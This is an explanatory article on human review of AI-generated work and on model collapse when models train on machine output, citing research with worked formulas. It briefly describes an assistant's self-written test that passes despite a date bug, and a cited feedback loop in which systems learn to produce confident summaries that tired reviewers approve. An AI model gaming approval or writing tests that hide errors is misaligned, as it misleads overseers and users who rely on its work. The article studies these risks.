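# Human Oversight of AI-Generated Work and the Risk of Machines Learning Only from Machines

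## How AI-generated work is reviewed and how it becomes training data

Human oversight of AI-generated work means having people check, correct and take responsibility for the text, code, images and analysis that AI systems produce. It matters when someone has to decide whether a contract clause or a piece of software is good enough to rely on. It also affects future models, because developers train them on some of this output, and errors that reviewers miss can end up in the training data. People disagree about how much human judgement the process needs and whether human reviewers do much good.

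### What a generative model does

A generative model is a program that learns from a large body of examples and then produces new items that resemble them. Its developers train it by measuring how poorly it predicts the examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions, rather than by writing rules of grammar or programming into it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training, called pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples.

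The result is a probability distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every piece of text, code or image the program could produce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write p for the distribution of the training text and p̂ for the model's approximation of it. The program produces something new by sampling from p̂. A language model typically draws one word or word fragment at random, with likelier ones drawn more often, adds it to the text, recalculates the likelihoods and draws again. Because the draws are random, the same request can produce different answers.

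Some of those answers will be wrong in a way that is hard to see. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all plausible but false. The model had learned the form of such statements, but it could not infer this date from patterns in other people's birthdays. The paper gives a lower bound on the error rate for arbitrary facts like this. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

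A second stage, post-training, makes the outputs that developers want more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is based on people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and code, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

### The work cycle

In most everyday use of these models, the model drafts, a person reviews the draft, and the result goes into use. Code is a good example because programmers had a formal review step long before AI.

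Suppose a developer at a French company asks an AI assistant for a function that reads the dates on customers' invoices. The assistant returns twelve tidy lines of code that treat the first number as the month, the American convention, so an invoice dated 03/04/2026 is recorded as 4 March instead of 3 April. The assistant also writes a test, which the code passes because the test date, 05/05/2026, is the same in both conventions.

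The developer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project on a site such as GitHub. An assistant that works as an agent, carrying out many steps without instructions for each, can submit it directly. A reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or refuse it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) describe the traditional picture of review, in which people inspect the code, discuss alternatives and improve it over several rounds. For pull requests from AI agents, they also count cases in which another agent does the review, agents and people share it, or nobody does it.

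A reviewer who knows French invoices may notice that the function gets the month wrong, but one with nine other review requests waiting may see tidy code and a passing test, and approve it. If that happens, the function starts dating invoices with the error still in it.

### The data cycle

The same twelve lines can later be used to train other models. Suppose the company keeps its project in a public repository, and a different developer gathers public code for a new model. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a collection, built for a coding model from the software company JetBrains. The team took permissively licensed source files from public repositories, removed duplicates, and added web pages that contain code. They also added synthetic datasets, including code reviews, explanations and translations from one programming language to another.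 The model trained on the raw code three times. The invoice function may carry no mark of its origin, so it could enter a collection like this as ordinary code.

Synthetic data is training data that a model produced, rather than data that people wrote or measured from the world. The invoice function is an accidental example. Developers also make synthetic data deliberately, such as machine translations between programming languages, and they usually filter it before use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the common steps: remove near-duplicates, discard incoherent text with the help of a reference model, apply rule-based format checks, and have a judge model score the samples. The invoice function could pass all of these because it is coherent, well formatted and runs. The reviewer, who knew the invoices, had the best chance of stopping it.

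AI-generated work can also become training data without being published. The maker of a coding assistant can record what users do with each suggestion. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (March 2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train its models on data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The policy excludes business customers. The data GitHub may collect include outputs that users accepted or modified, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

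The coding tool Cursor offers a worked case of how acceptance becomes a training signal. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of their scoring rule. A suggestion that the user accepts earns 0.75, one that the user rejects costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average score for showing a suggestion is

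0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

That is positive only when p exceeds 25%, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only above that threshold. When they wrote, releasing a new version to users and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### The reviewer as a filter

On either route, the decision to approve or refuse work also affects training. Approving the invoice function puts it into use and adds it to the training examples. Refusing it keeps it out of the project's code or, under a rule like Cursor's, makes similar suggestions less likely in future.

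Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, express this filtering mathematically. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which gave users four pictures for each request. Users chose which to enlarge, and only the enlarged ones entered a dataset, JourneyDB. In the general version a person sees K candidates, x₁ to x_K. Each has a reward r(x), a number for how much the person likes it, and the person picks candidate x_k with probability

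e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)].

The next model trains on the drafts that reviewers pick. Suppose half of a model's drafts are tidy and half are messy, and a reviewer compares two at a time. When one is tidy and the other messy, the reviewer picks the tidy one three times out of four. Tidy drafts then make up 62.5% of the picks. If a new model produces tidy drafts at exactly that rate, a second round of the same review raises their share to about 74%.

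The reward in this formula represents what the chooser likes, which may not be what is correct. If reviewers favour tidy code and do not notice that it misreads dates, the filter will keep tidy code that misreads dates. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop of this kind, in which tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training counts the approvals as successes, and later systems produce more summaries that tired people will approve.

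### Where people enter

Reviewing a finished draft is only one of the jobs that people do in the two cycles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how much human labour goes into labelling data and into some kinds of post-training, and somebody has to decide what the system is for in the first place. For the invoice function the roles look like this:

| Role | In the code example | Cycle |
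|---|---|---|
| Writing original data | Programmers write the code from which the assistant first learns | Data |
| Rating outputs during training | Raters compare two versions of a function and mark the better one | Data |
| Approving individual outputs | A reviewer accepts or refuses the pull request | Both |
| Auditing samples | An engineer rechecks fifty of last month's changes and finds the date error | Work, and data if the finding changes later training |
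| Setting the goal | The company specifies French invoices; the model's developer decides what training rewards | Both |

Writers have used "human in the loop" for nearly all of these. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and machine learning, where the person's responses can become training material. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of a process, and involved interaction throughout. The narrow meaning, that a person must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect, is the most useful for comparing arguments.

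*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If the output cannot take effect, the person is a gate, and is in the loop. If the output takes effect anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch, and is on the loop. An influential scale of automation treats these as neighbouring levels. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, because a reviewer's silence stops the process in the first case and lets it continue in the second.

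People can oversee an AI's work by approving it before it takes effect, as with a pull request that needs a signature, or by stopping it when necessary, as when an engineer watches a dashboard while an agent merges its own changes. Many products combine the two. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes settings under which its model Claude needs approval for each action of a given type. It also describes a "Plan Mode", in which the user approves a whole plan beforehand and can interrupt while Claude carries out the steps.

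People can also supervise from a greater distance. Baum and Laux include weekly audits, which come too late to change the decisions they examine but can change future ones, and limits that a person sets in advance and revises with experience. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "over the loop" for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. It describes a tradeoff: approving each output gives the strongest control but is the slowest, while reviewing totals scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

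A person can have a formal role in reviewing an AI system's work and still be unable to evaluate it. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that sorts students' requests for help. A member of staff sees a summary and three options: approve, edit or refer. The staff member formally makes the decision, but may have no way to tell why the system chose a category or what the summary left out.

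### Checks, and the people who make them

An outside check tests output against a standard that does not depend on the model under test, such as a proof checker, a measurement or an independent expert. A self-check uses a test the model made itself. The assistant's test with the date 05/05/2026 was a self-check, and it was useless here because that date reads the same whether the day or the month comes first. Running the function on a hundred real invoices whose dates the accounts department already knows would be an outside check. A second AI model is harder to classify because, although it is a different program, it may have learned from much the same data and make the same mistakes.

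Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, or to miss problems the machine did not flag. For example, a reviewer may see that a test passed and look no further. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes the European Union's AI Act, which requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

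Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of practice. A programmer who has not written date-handling code for years may forget that the order of day and month can cause errors. A newcomer who has always left such code to an AI assistant never acquired the skill, so a refresher course cannot restore it.

### Four positions and the questions between them

There are roughly four views on how much human judgement the two cycles need. The first is that models need a continuing supply of human data, because repeated training on model output can cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety. The second is that an outside check matters more than human authorship, so an automatic check can replace people where a good one exists. The third is that people must review the work and answer for it, as the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The fourth is that human review is often a formality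 in which people sign off on the work but catch few errors.

A person can hold more than one of these, perhaps the first for poetry and the second for mathematical proofs. Where their holders do part, much of the disagreement turns on four questions of fact:

- How closely does real training resemble a closed loop, in which each model learns only from the output of the model before it? The strength of the argument from model collapse depends on this.
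- Can people trust one AI system to check another's work? If they cannot, automatic checking reaches little further than proofs, tests and measurements.
- How often do people catch errors in AI-generated work? The catch rate, the share of a machine's errors that a reviewer finds, bears directly on whether review is a safeguard or a formality.
- Does working with AI erode the skills that checking requires? The telling measure is unaided performance, how well someone does the task without the tool, and if it falls, a review step that works today may stop working while the procedure on paper stays the same.

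## The view that models need a continuing supply of human data

The first argument for human data is that a model keeps only some of the information about the world in the text, photographs and measurements that people gather. A second model trained only on the first model's output can learn about the world only what the first one kept, and it loses a little more. Later models trained the same way cannot recover the lost information, because it is not in their training data.

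*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this argument widely known. The paper defines model collapse as a degenerative process over successive rounds of training, in which each model's output pollutes the next model's training data. In early collapse, the model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and usually has far less variety.

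Early collapse is easy to miss. Suppose one invoice in a thousand has the month in Roman numerals, as in 3.IV.2026. A model that can no longer read this form still reads the other 999 correctly, so its average score barely changes. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis from Munich, also argues that average performance can look stable while rare patterns dwindle. Collapse becomes obvious in its late stage, when the outputs all start to look alike.

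### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace the process to three kinds of error, which can build on one another from round to round.

The main type of error is statistical approximation error. Any finite sample will leave something out by chance, and the error disappears only as the sample size approaches infinity.

Functional expressivity error comes from the limits of the model family. Suppose half of a company's customers pay around day 10 and half around day 60. A single bell curve fitted to the payment times will centre on day 35, when hardly anybody pays, and more data will not help. On its own, this error adds inaccuracy only in the first generation, because a single bell curve can fit the output of another.

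Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure. The usual method of adjusting a model's weights favours some solutions over others, and the quantity it minimises may be a poor stand-in for what developers want. This error would remain even with unlimited data and a model family that could represent the truth exactly.

A more flexible model does not necessarily help, because it may reproduce the noise in its training data instead of cancelling some of it out. An overfitted model can give high probability to cases for which it had no evidence. It then generates such cases, and the next model cannot distinguish them from real ones.

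### What finite samples lose

The mathematics is clearest when sampling is the only source of error. If a model copies frequencies exactly and 3 of its 1,000 training invoices use Roman numerals, each invoice it generates has a 0.3% chance of using them.

Now let the true frequency be 1 in 1,000, and let the model generate 1,000 invoices to train its successor. Each invoice lacks Roman numerals with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them do is

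0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

In 37% of cases, then, the next model's training data contains no Roman numerals, so the model gives them a probability of zero and never produces one. In the other 63% the form survives, but its frequency may have changed to 2 or 3 in 1,000, and the next round starts from the new figure. In a closed loop, frequencies rise and fall in this way until they reach zero, and the loss is then permanent.

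Shumailov and colleagues show that an item with frequency q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q. The Roman numerals therefore have a 99.9% chance of disappearing and a 0.1% chance of ending up on every invoice.

"Eventually" may be a long time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long. If a rare item appears λ times in the original dataset, the chance that it has gone after k rounds is approximately

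e^(−λg_k), where g₁ = 1 and each later value is g_(k+1) = 1 − e^(−g_k).

Putting numbers into the formula gives these chances of loss:

| Appearances in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically zero | practically zero | 14% |

Common items are fairly safe. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model close to this ideal would need a very large number of rounds to lose relatively frequent words and phrases. The argument for human data is much stronger for items that appear only once or twice. The birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss, which occur exactly once in the training text, belong in the top row of the table, and much specialist knowledge probably does too.

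A similar calculation covers variety as a whole. Measure variety as the chance that two random outputs of a model differ, and let each round's training set contain M items. Two outputs of the next model are copies of items in that set. With probability 1/M they are copies of the same item, so they match. Otherwise they are copies of two separate items, which differ as often as two outputs of the old model did. Expected variety therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per round, and after n rounds the share remaining is

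(1 − 1/M)^n.

After 100 rounds, about 37% is left with M = 100, about 90% with M = 1,000, and about 99.99% with M = 1,000,000. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), which analyses a simple statistical model of language, concludes that training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse. That is correct for the closed loop, but with large samples collapse can take more rounds than anyone would run.

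### Why a fitted curve drifts and narrows

Many models estimate quantities instead of copying items. The standard example is the normal distribution, or bell curve. The first curve describes payment times with mean μ and variance σ². In each round, someone draws M values from the current curve and calculates their mean and variance, which define the next curve.

The average of M draws misses the mean of the curve they came from by a random error, whose variance is σ²/M in the first round. The second round starts from the slightly wrong mean and adds an error of its own. Nothing pulls the estimate back towards the true value, because nobody looks at the real payments again. If the variance estimate is unbiased, each round contributes σ²/M on average, so after n rounds the variance of the estimated mean is

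σ²/M + σ²/M + … + σ²/M = nσ²/M.

The mean takes a random walk. If the payment times have a standard deviation of 10 days and M is 100, the standard error is 1 day after one round and 10 days after 100 rounds, as large as the original standard deviation. The formula also shows that a single synthetic round doubles the variance, because it involves two fits instead of one. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) cites earlier statistical work that found the same doubling for fitted models more generally.

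The variance, which measures the distribution's spread, shrinks to zero even though each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages exactly 1. Equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel when multiplied. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original, and over many rounds these losses accumulate. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with a fixed sample size the variance converges to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without bound.

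*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) helps to reconcile these two seemingly contradictory results with a case in which the mean is known and only the variance has to be estimated. The average error in the variance keeps growing, even though the probability that the variance has fallen below any given level approaches one. This happens because a few runs with an enormous variance raise the average error, while in nearly all the others the variance shrinks towards zero. "Collapse" can therefore refer to either growing average error or vanishing variety, and readers need to check which is meant.

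Suresh and colleagues estimate that the narrowing takes roughly as many rounds as there are samples in each round. As the spread shrinks, the mean takes smaller random steps until it stops at an arbitrary point. The final model generates only that one value, which is probably wrong.

Larger samples slow all of this down, but in a closed loop they must keep growing. When the sample size changes from round to round, the error in the mean is proportional to 1/M₀ + 1/M₁ + 1/M₂ and so on. Xu and colleagues show that the sample must grow faster than linearly. Under linear growth, the sum behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. If the sample doubles every round, the total error never exceeds twice that of the first fit to real data, but the cost of generating and processing the data also doubles every round.

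Simulations in the supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* follow the same pattern. With fewer than about 100,000 samples per round, the mean and spread of a bell curve both shifted noticeably during the run. Another simulation fitted a model made of two bell curves, using 1,000 samples per round. By round 50 the model's distribution was completely different from the original data, and by round 2,000 it had almost no spread. In a separate test, a small image model generated handwritten digits, and its images at generation 20 looked like blends of all the digits.

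### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with about 125 million weights, which was small even then. Training from scratch in every round would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned the model instead, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a particular body of text.

The text was wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The team cut it into blocks of 64 tokens (words or word fragments) and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

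The researchers measured the results by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity shows how poorly a model predicts the next token. A value of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles.

In one version, later generations saw none of the original data. They did worse than the model trained on real text by 20 to 28 points but still far better than the untuned model, so they had learned part of the task from generated text alone. In the other version, each new generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and the team reports only minor degradation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to preserve human data, because a modest amount helped considerably. However, the second version also used ten passes through the data instead of five,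 which may explain part of the difference.

More and more of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. Later generations also began to produce new mistakes that had built up along the chain, in the form of sequences that the original model would hardly ever have produced.

The sample outputs all continue a passage about who designed medieval parish church towers. The model trained on real text produced a muddled paragraph on revival architecture that dated one church to both the 18th century and the late 19th. Generation 1 placed St Peter's Basilica in both Rome and Buenos Aires. Generation 5 listed languages that something had been translated into, and generation 7 made up a quotation from an interview with *The New York Times*. Generation 9 described jackrabbits with black, white, blue,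 red and yellow tails.

Text generators often repeat themselves in this way, so the team checked whether repetition was causing the collapse. They penalised repeated phrases and ran the experiment again. Perplexity doubled compared with the original runs, and the models were still at least as prone to collapse.

The experiment's setup may have affected how severe the collapse looked. The first model in the chain was already confused about churches, so its successors had poor material from the start. The team also generated the text by beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuations. It tends to leave out rare phrasing even when the model has learned it, so some of the lost variety may come from that choice. However, they used the model that performed best on the original task as the base for later generations, which they say may have made the collapse look milder than it would be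 in practice.

### Image models in three kinds of loop

Shumailov and colleagues only fine-tuned their language model, which left open what would happen if each generation were trained from scratch. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) trained image models this way in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, named by analogy with mad cow disease. The researchers use the term when the distance between a model's output and real data grows from one generation to the next.

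Their main experiments used a face generator, StyleGAN2, and a diffusion model that produced handwritten digits. A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The team scored the quality of the images (how realistic they were) separately from their diversity (how much of the range of real images they covered), and compared three arrangements:

| Loop | What each new model trains on | What happened |
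|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only images from earlier models | Quality or diversity fell within a few generations |
| Synthetic augmentation | Synthetic images plus the same fixed set of real ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | Synthetic images plus new real ones every round | No continuing decline, if there was enough new data |

In the fully synthetic loop, the first generation of faces had a faint cross-hatched pattern, which became more prominent with each generation and was obvious by the fifth. The digits were illegible by generation 10.

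People usually pick the best images a model generates, or adjust a setting that makes it stick to its more typical outputs. Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and found that it changes which kind of damage occurs. With it, the digits stayed realistic, but the model ended up producing little more than one version of each. Reviewers who select for quality, as in the Midjourney filter that Ferbach and colleagues describe, can likewise keep the images looking good while the range narrows faster than it would have without them.

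The synthetic augmentation loop is the more worrying result for developers who hope that an archive of real data will protect them. The face generator got worse even though it had access to the complete set of real photographs in every round. Later research has not settled whether this decline is inevitable. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) presents a training method for image models that, in its experiments, fully prevented the decline in this kind of loop without any new outside information.

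Fresh data worked better. In one test, each generation of the digit model trained on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones. The error levelled off at the same value whether the first model had started with 2,000 real images or 3,000, so the early models' mistakes did not last. Some synthetic data even helped, because it carried over information from real images used to train earlier generations.

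In simulations with bell curves and biased sampling, too much synthetic data reversed this benefit, making the result worse than using the new real data alone. The tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data also fell as the amount of real data rose. This suggests that synthetic data is most useful to people with few real examples, who are also the least able to supply fresh ones.

### The effect of a small synthetic share

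The damage described so far builds up over several rounds of training. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that a single round can be enough, even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic. They use "collapse" differently, to mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. That would matter a great deal to developers, who have long relied on more data to produce better models.

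Their proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs. Suppose there are d inputs and n training examples, and that random noise in the answers has variance σ². A share p₂ of the examples is synthetic. These have the same kinds of inputs as the real ones, but their answers follow a slightly different rule. The average squared gap between the two rules' answers is c². When n is much larger than d, the error on real data is approximately

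σ²d/n + p₂²c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not contain n, so the total cannot fall below it. The second term arises because the fitted rule ends up a fraction p₂ of the way from the correct rule to the wrong one, however many examples there are.

With a 1% synthetic share, the floor is c²/10,000. If σ² and c² are 1 and d is 100, the first term is 100/n, which falls to the floor of 0.0001 at a million examples. Beyond that point, the floor created by the synthetic examples is the larger part of the error. Going from one million examples to ten million would cut the error by 90% with only real data, but by 45% with the 1% mixture. If the synthetic share were 10%, the floor would be 0.01, and the first term would reach it at 10,000 examples.

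So the headline claim is true under its assumptions, but the harm from a 1% share may be very small. The claim also depends heavily on the assumptions that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, that the synthetic answers are wrong in a consistent direction (random mistakes would average out), and that c² does not shrink as the models that generate the data improve. Giving the synthetic examples less weight does not solve the problem, because with enough data the best weight for them approaches zero.

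The formula applies whether humans or machines produced the bad examples. Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any training data whose distribution deviates from the real one, so a team of human labellers who shared one misconception would create the same floor. The result is therefore a better argument for accurate data than for human data as such.

In their experiments, small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits did stop improving when part of their training data had synthetic labels. The team also trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on simple children's stories mixed with stories from another copy of the model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The team expected the improvement to level off eventually, but the language experiment did not reach that point. The "original" stories were also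 synthetic, written by an earlier model called Mixtral, so the experiment tested the effect of diluting a stronger model's text with a weaker model's.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a later and larger study, found more mixed results. A single round of training on synthetic text did not necessarily make models worse. Mixing natural text with synthetic rephrasings of it could speed up learning considerably, but textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch often did harm, even when natural text made up most of the mixture. The kind of synthetic data evidently matters as well as the amount, as the c² in the formula would suggest.

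The experiments by Shumailov, Alemohammad, Dohmatob and their colleagues date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are tiny by today's standards. They show that the mechanism is real and can act within a few generations, but not how fast it would act in a current frontier model. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still describe collapse as inevitable with purely synthetic training and nearly impossible to reverse.

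### Records of origin, preserved data and new human work

People who hold this view first want to know where data came from. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could track model-written text at the scale of the web. They suggest that the organisations that build and deploy language models share the information needed to establish its origin. Alemohammad and colleagues discuss watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer adds to a model's output so that others can recognise the output and filter it out. They also warn that a watermark is itself an artefact, which repeated training might amplify just as it amplified the cross-hatching on the faces.

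Records also matter for the mathematical remedies. Dohmatob and colleagues examined a method that restores the benefit of larger datasets by mixing real and synthetic data over several rounds. It requires a large volume of real data and a clear label on every example showing whether it is real or synthetic. In their tests, it did worse than training on the real data alone.

They also want developers to preserve existing human data. Shumailov and colleagues write of a "first mover advantage" for those who collected text from the web before language models were widely used. Newcomers cannot go back and collect the same text. Retaining some of it is the simplest known protection, and according to *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), later researchers proposed this remedy in response to the first alarming results.

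Because average scores can hide early collapse, Xie and Hu recommend watching for more specific symptoms, such as a falling number of distinct phrases and poor performance on rare names and topics. A developer who sees these symptoms can return to an earlier version of the model while it still exists.

Archived data is not enough on this view, so models need a continuing supply of new data. Shumailov and colleagues ask that new data from sources other than language models remain available over time. They argue that a model that loses information about rare events will treat marginalised groups less fairly, because such events often concern those groups. Alemohammad and colleagues give the example of hospitals that pool synthetic scans to protect patients' privacy, and advise checking that the scans are varied and free of artefacts and adding as many real images as possible, preferably new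 ones.

The world also changes after the data is collected. If a tax authority adds a new field to invoices next year, no existing collection will contain an example of it, and somebody will have to fill in the first examples correctly.

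## The view that an outside check matters more than human authorship

The first examples of a new invoice field have to come from outside the model, but the tax authority's software could supply them as well as a person could. People who think an outside check matters more than human authorship accept that a model trained only on its predecessor's output loses information, but they blame the lack of correction rather than the machine authorship. They think models can keep learning from machine-written data as long as something outside the models keeps correcting the errors.

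### Keeping the old data

Most early collapse experiments used replacement, discarding the old data after each round and training the next model on new synthetic data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with accumulation, which keeps the old data and adds each round's synthetic data to it.

Their clearest result concerns linear regression. Each round has T examples with d inputs, and the random noise in the answers has variance σ². The first model learns from real answers. It then answers the same T questions itself, with new noise added, and the next model learns from those answers. Dohmatob and colleagues had already worked out the average error on real data under replacement. Counting the fit to real answers as round one, the error at round n is

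σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that under accumulation it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in brackets always stays below π²/6, or about 1.645.

The squares come from averaging. Before round n, the collection holds n − 1 batches, and the current model is the best fit to all of them. Fitting the new batch alone would give the current model plus a random error e. Since the new batch makes up only 1/n of the enlarged collection, the fit moves by e/n, which adds e²/n² to the squared error on average. If each new batch replaces the earlier data, it is the whole collection, so every round adds the full e² on average.

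With 100 inputs, 1,101 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. By round 20, the error is 2.0 if each round's data replaces the earlier data and 0.16 if the data accumulates, even though real answers then make up only 5% of the accumulated collection.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third arrangement, in which the developer discards the old data but generates a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one. The error still grows without limit, though much more slowly:

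| What the model trains on | Error at round 20, as a multiple of round one | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data, same amount each round | 20 | Grows in proportion to the number of rounds |
| New synthetic data, growing amount | 3.6 | Grows slowly, without limit |
| All old data plus new synthetic data | 1.6 | Stays below 1.645 |

Keeping old data limits the damage, but no later model is better than the first on average. The synthetic answers contain no information about the world that the real batch lacked, so any improvement has to come from another source. A developer in this position would do best to stop after round one.

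The team also trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, from scratch on simple children's stories. Replacing the data each round made the models steadily worse, and by round eight one was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the data accumulated instead, later models predicted unseen stories at least as well as the first. This supports the second view, because earlier language models, not people, had written the "real" stories that stayed in the training data and kept these models stable.

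The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. A model that generates the shapes of drug molecules held steady over eight rounds of accumulation. A face generator still got worse, though far more slowly than under replacement. Its faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

### Rival definitions of collapse

Whether that face generator collapsed depends on the definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 research papers and found eight definitions. Three concern the average error on real data: any rise, a catastrophic rise or growth without limit. Four concern the range of outputs: variety shrinks towards nothing, distinct types blend or disappear, rare cases vanish, or the model produces cases absent from the real data. The eighth is a change in how much a model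 improves with more data.

Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same graph. When Alemohammad and colleagues kept the real photographs in every round, their face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. A hospital choosing an image generator would presumably care that the error had doubled, whether or not that counts as collapse.

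Xu and colleagues object to defining model collapse by averaging over many imagined training runs, because a developer normally pays for only one. They would instead say a model collapses if, even with plenty of data, a single long run is practically certain to end up some fixed distance from the truth.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that average error will probably not grow without limit when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, so this is not an independent assessment of it. But the team expects models to lose some rare cases and cannot say how many. They know of no theory about how replacing real data, rather than adding to it, affects anything except average error.

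Accumulation protects rare cases if the model copies frequencies exactly. The three invoices with Roman numerals remain in the collection, so the form can never disappear permanently. But real models copy imperfectly, as the missing glasses show, so they may fail to reproduce an example even when it stays in the training data.

### One outside data point in every round

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, studied a much smaller safeguard than a permanent archive. The developer discards the whole dataset after each round but adds a little outside data to the next one. They analysed exponential families, which are simple models that a few averages describe completely. For example, a model of whether customers pay on time needs only one average, the share who do.

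Suppose 70 out of 100 real customers pay on time. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, picks the model under which the training data is most probable. Here, that model generates on-time payers with probability 70%. A dataset of 100 generated customers will contain 70 on-time payers on average, but any one dataset may contain 66. A model trained on that dataset then generates on-time payers with probability 66%.

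From then on the expected share is 66%, because no later round refers to the real customers. The share is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

As with the Roman numerals, the random changes from round to round stop only when one kind of customer has disappeared. If 70% of customers pay on time at the start, 70% of runs end with everyone paying on time and 30% end with nobody doing so. Jangjoo and colleagues prove more generally that, in models whose averages have fixed limits, the averages drift until every generated item gives the same values.

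Now add one real customer to each round's M generated ones. If the model's share is p and the true share is q, the expected share in the next dataset is

(Mp + q)/(M + 1) = p + (q − p)/(M + 1).

The second term pulls the model towards the truth. With M = 10,000, it moves the share by at most a hundredth of a percentage point per round, whereas a random step can typically move it by half a point. Surprisingly, even such a weak pull has an effect.

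It works because the pull always points towards q, while the random steps partly cancel. Over M rounds, random steps of size 1/√M add up to roughly √M × 1/√M = 1, the whole range from 0% to 100%. Pulls of size 1/M add up to about the same distance. Generating more customers per round slows the drift and the pull equally, so one outside point can prevent collapse however small a fraction of the data it is.

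Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the model will have each possible setting θ in the long run. With m outside points per round and no other source of information, the probability is proportional to

e^(−2m·D(q‖θ)),

where D(q‖θ) measures how far the model is from the outside source. M does not appear in the formula. In simulations with simple physical models, which ran for ten million rounds, the results matched it well.

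The developer has to add the outside data point at every retraining. A point added only once would disappear with the rest of that round's data, and the drift would resume.

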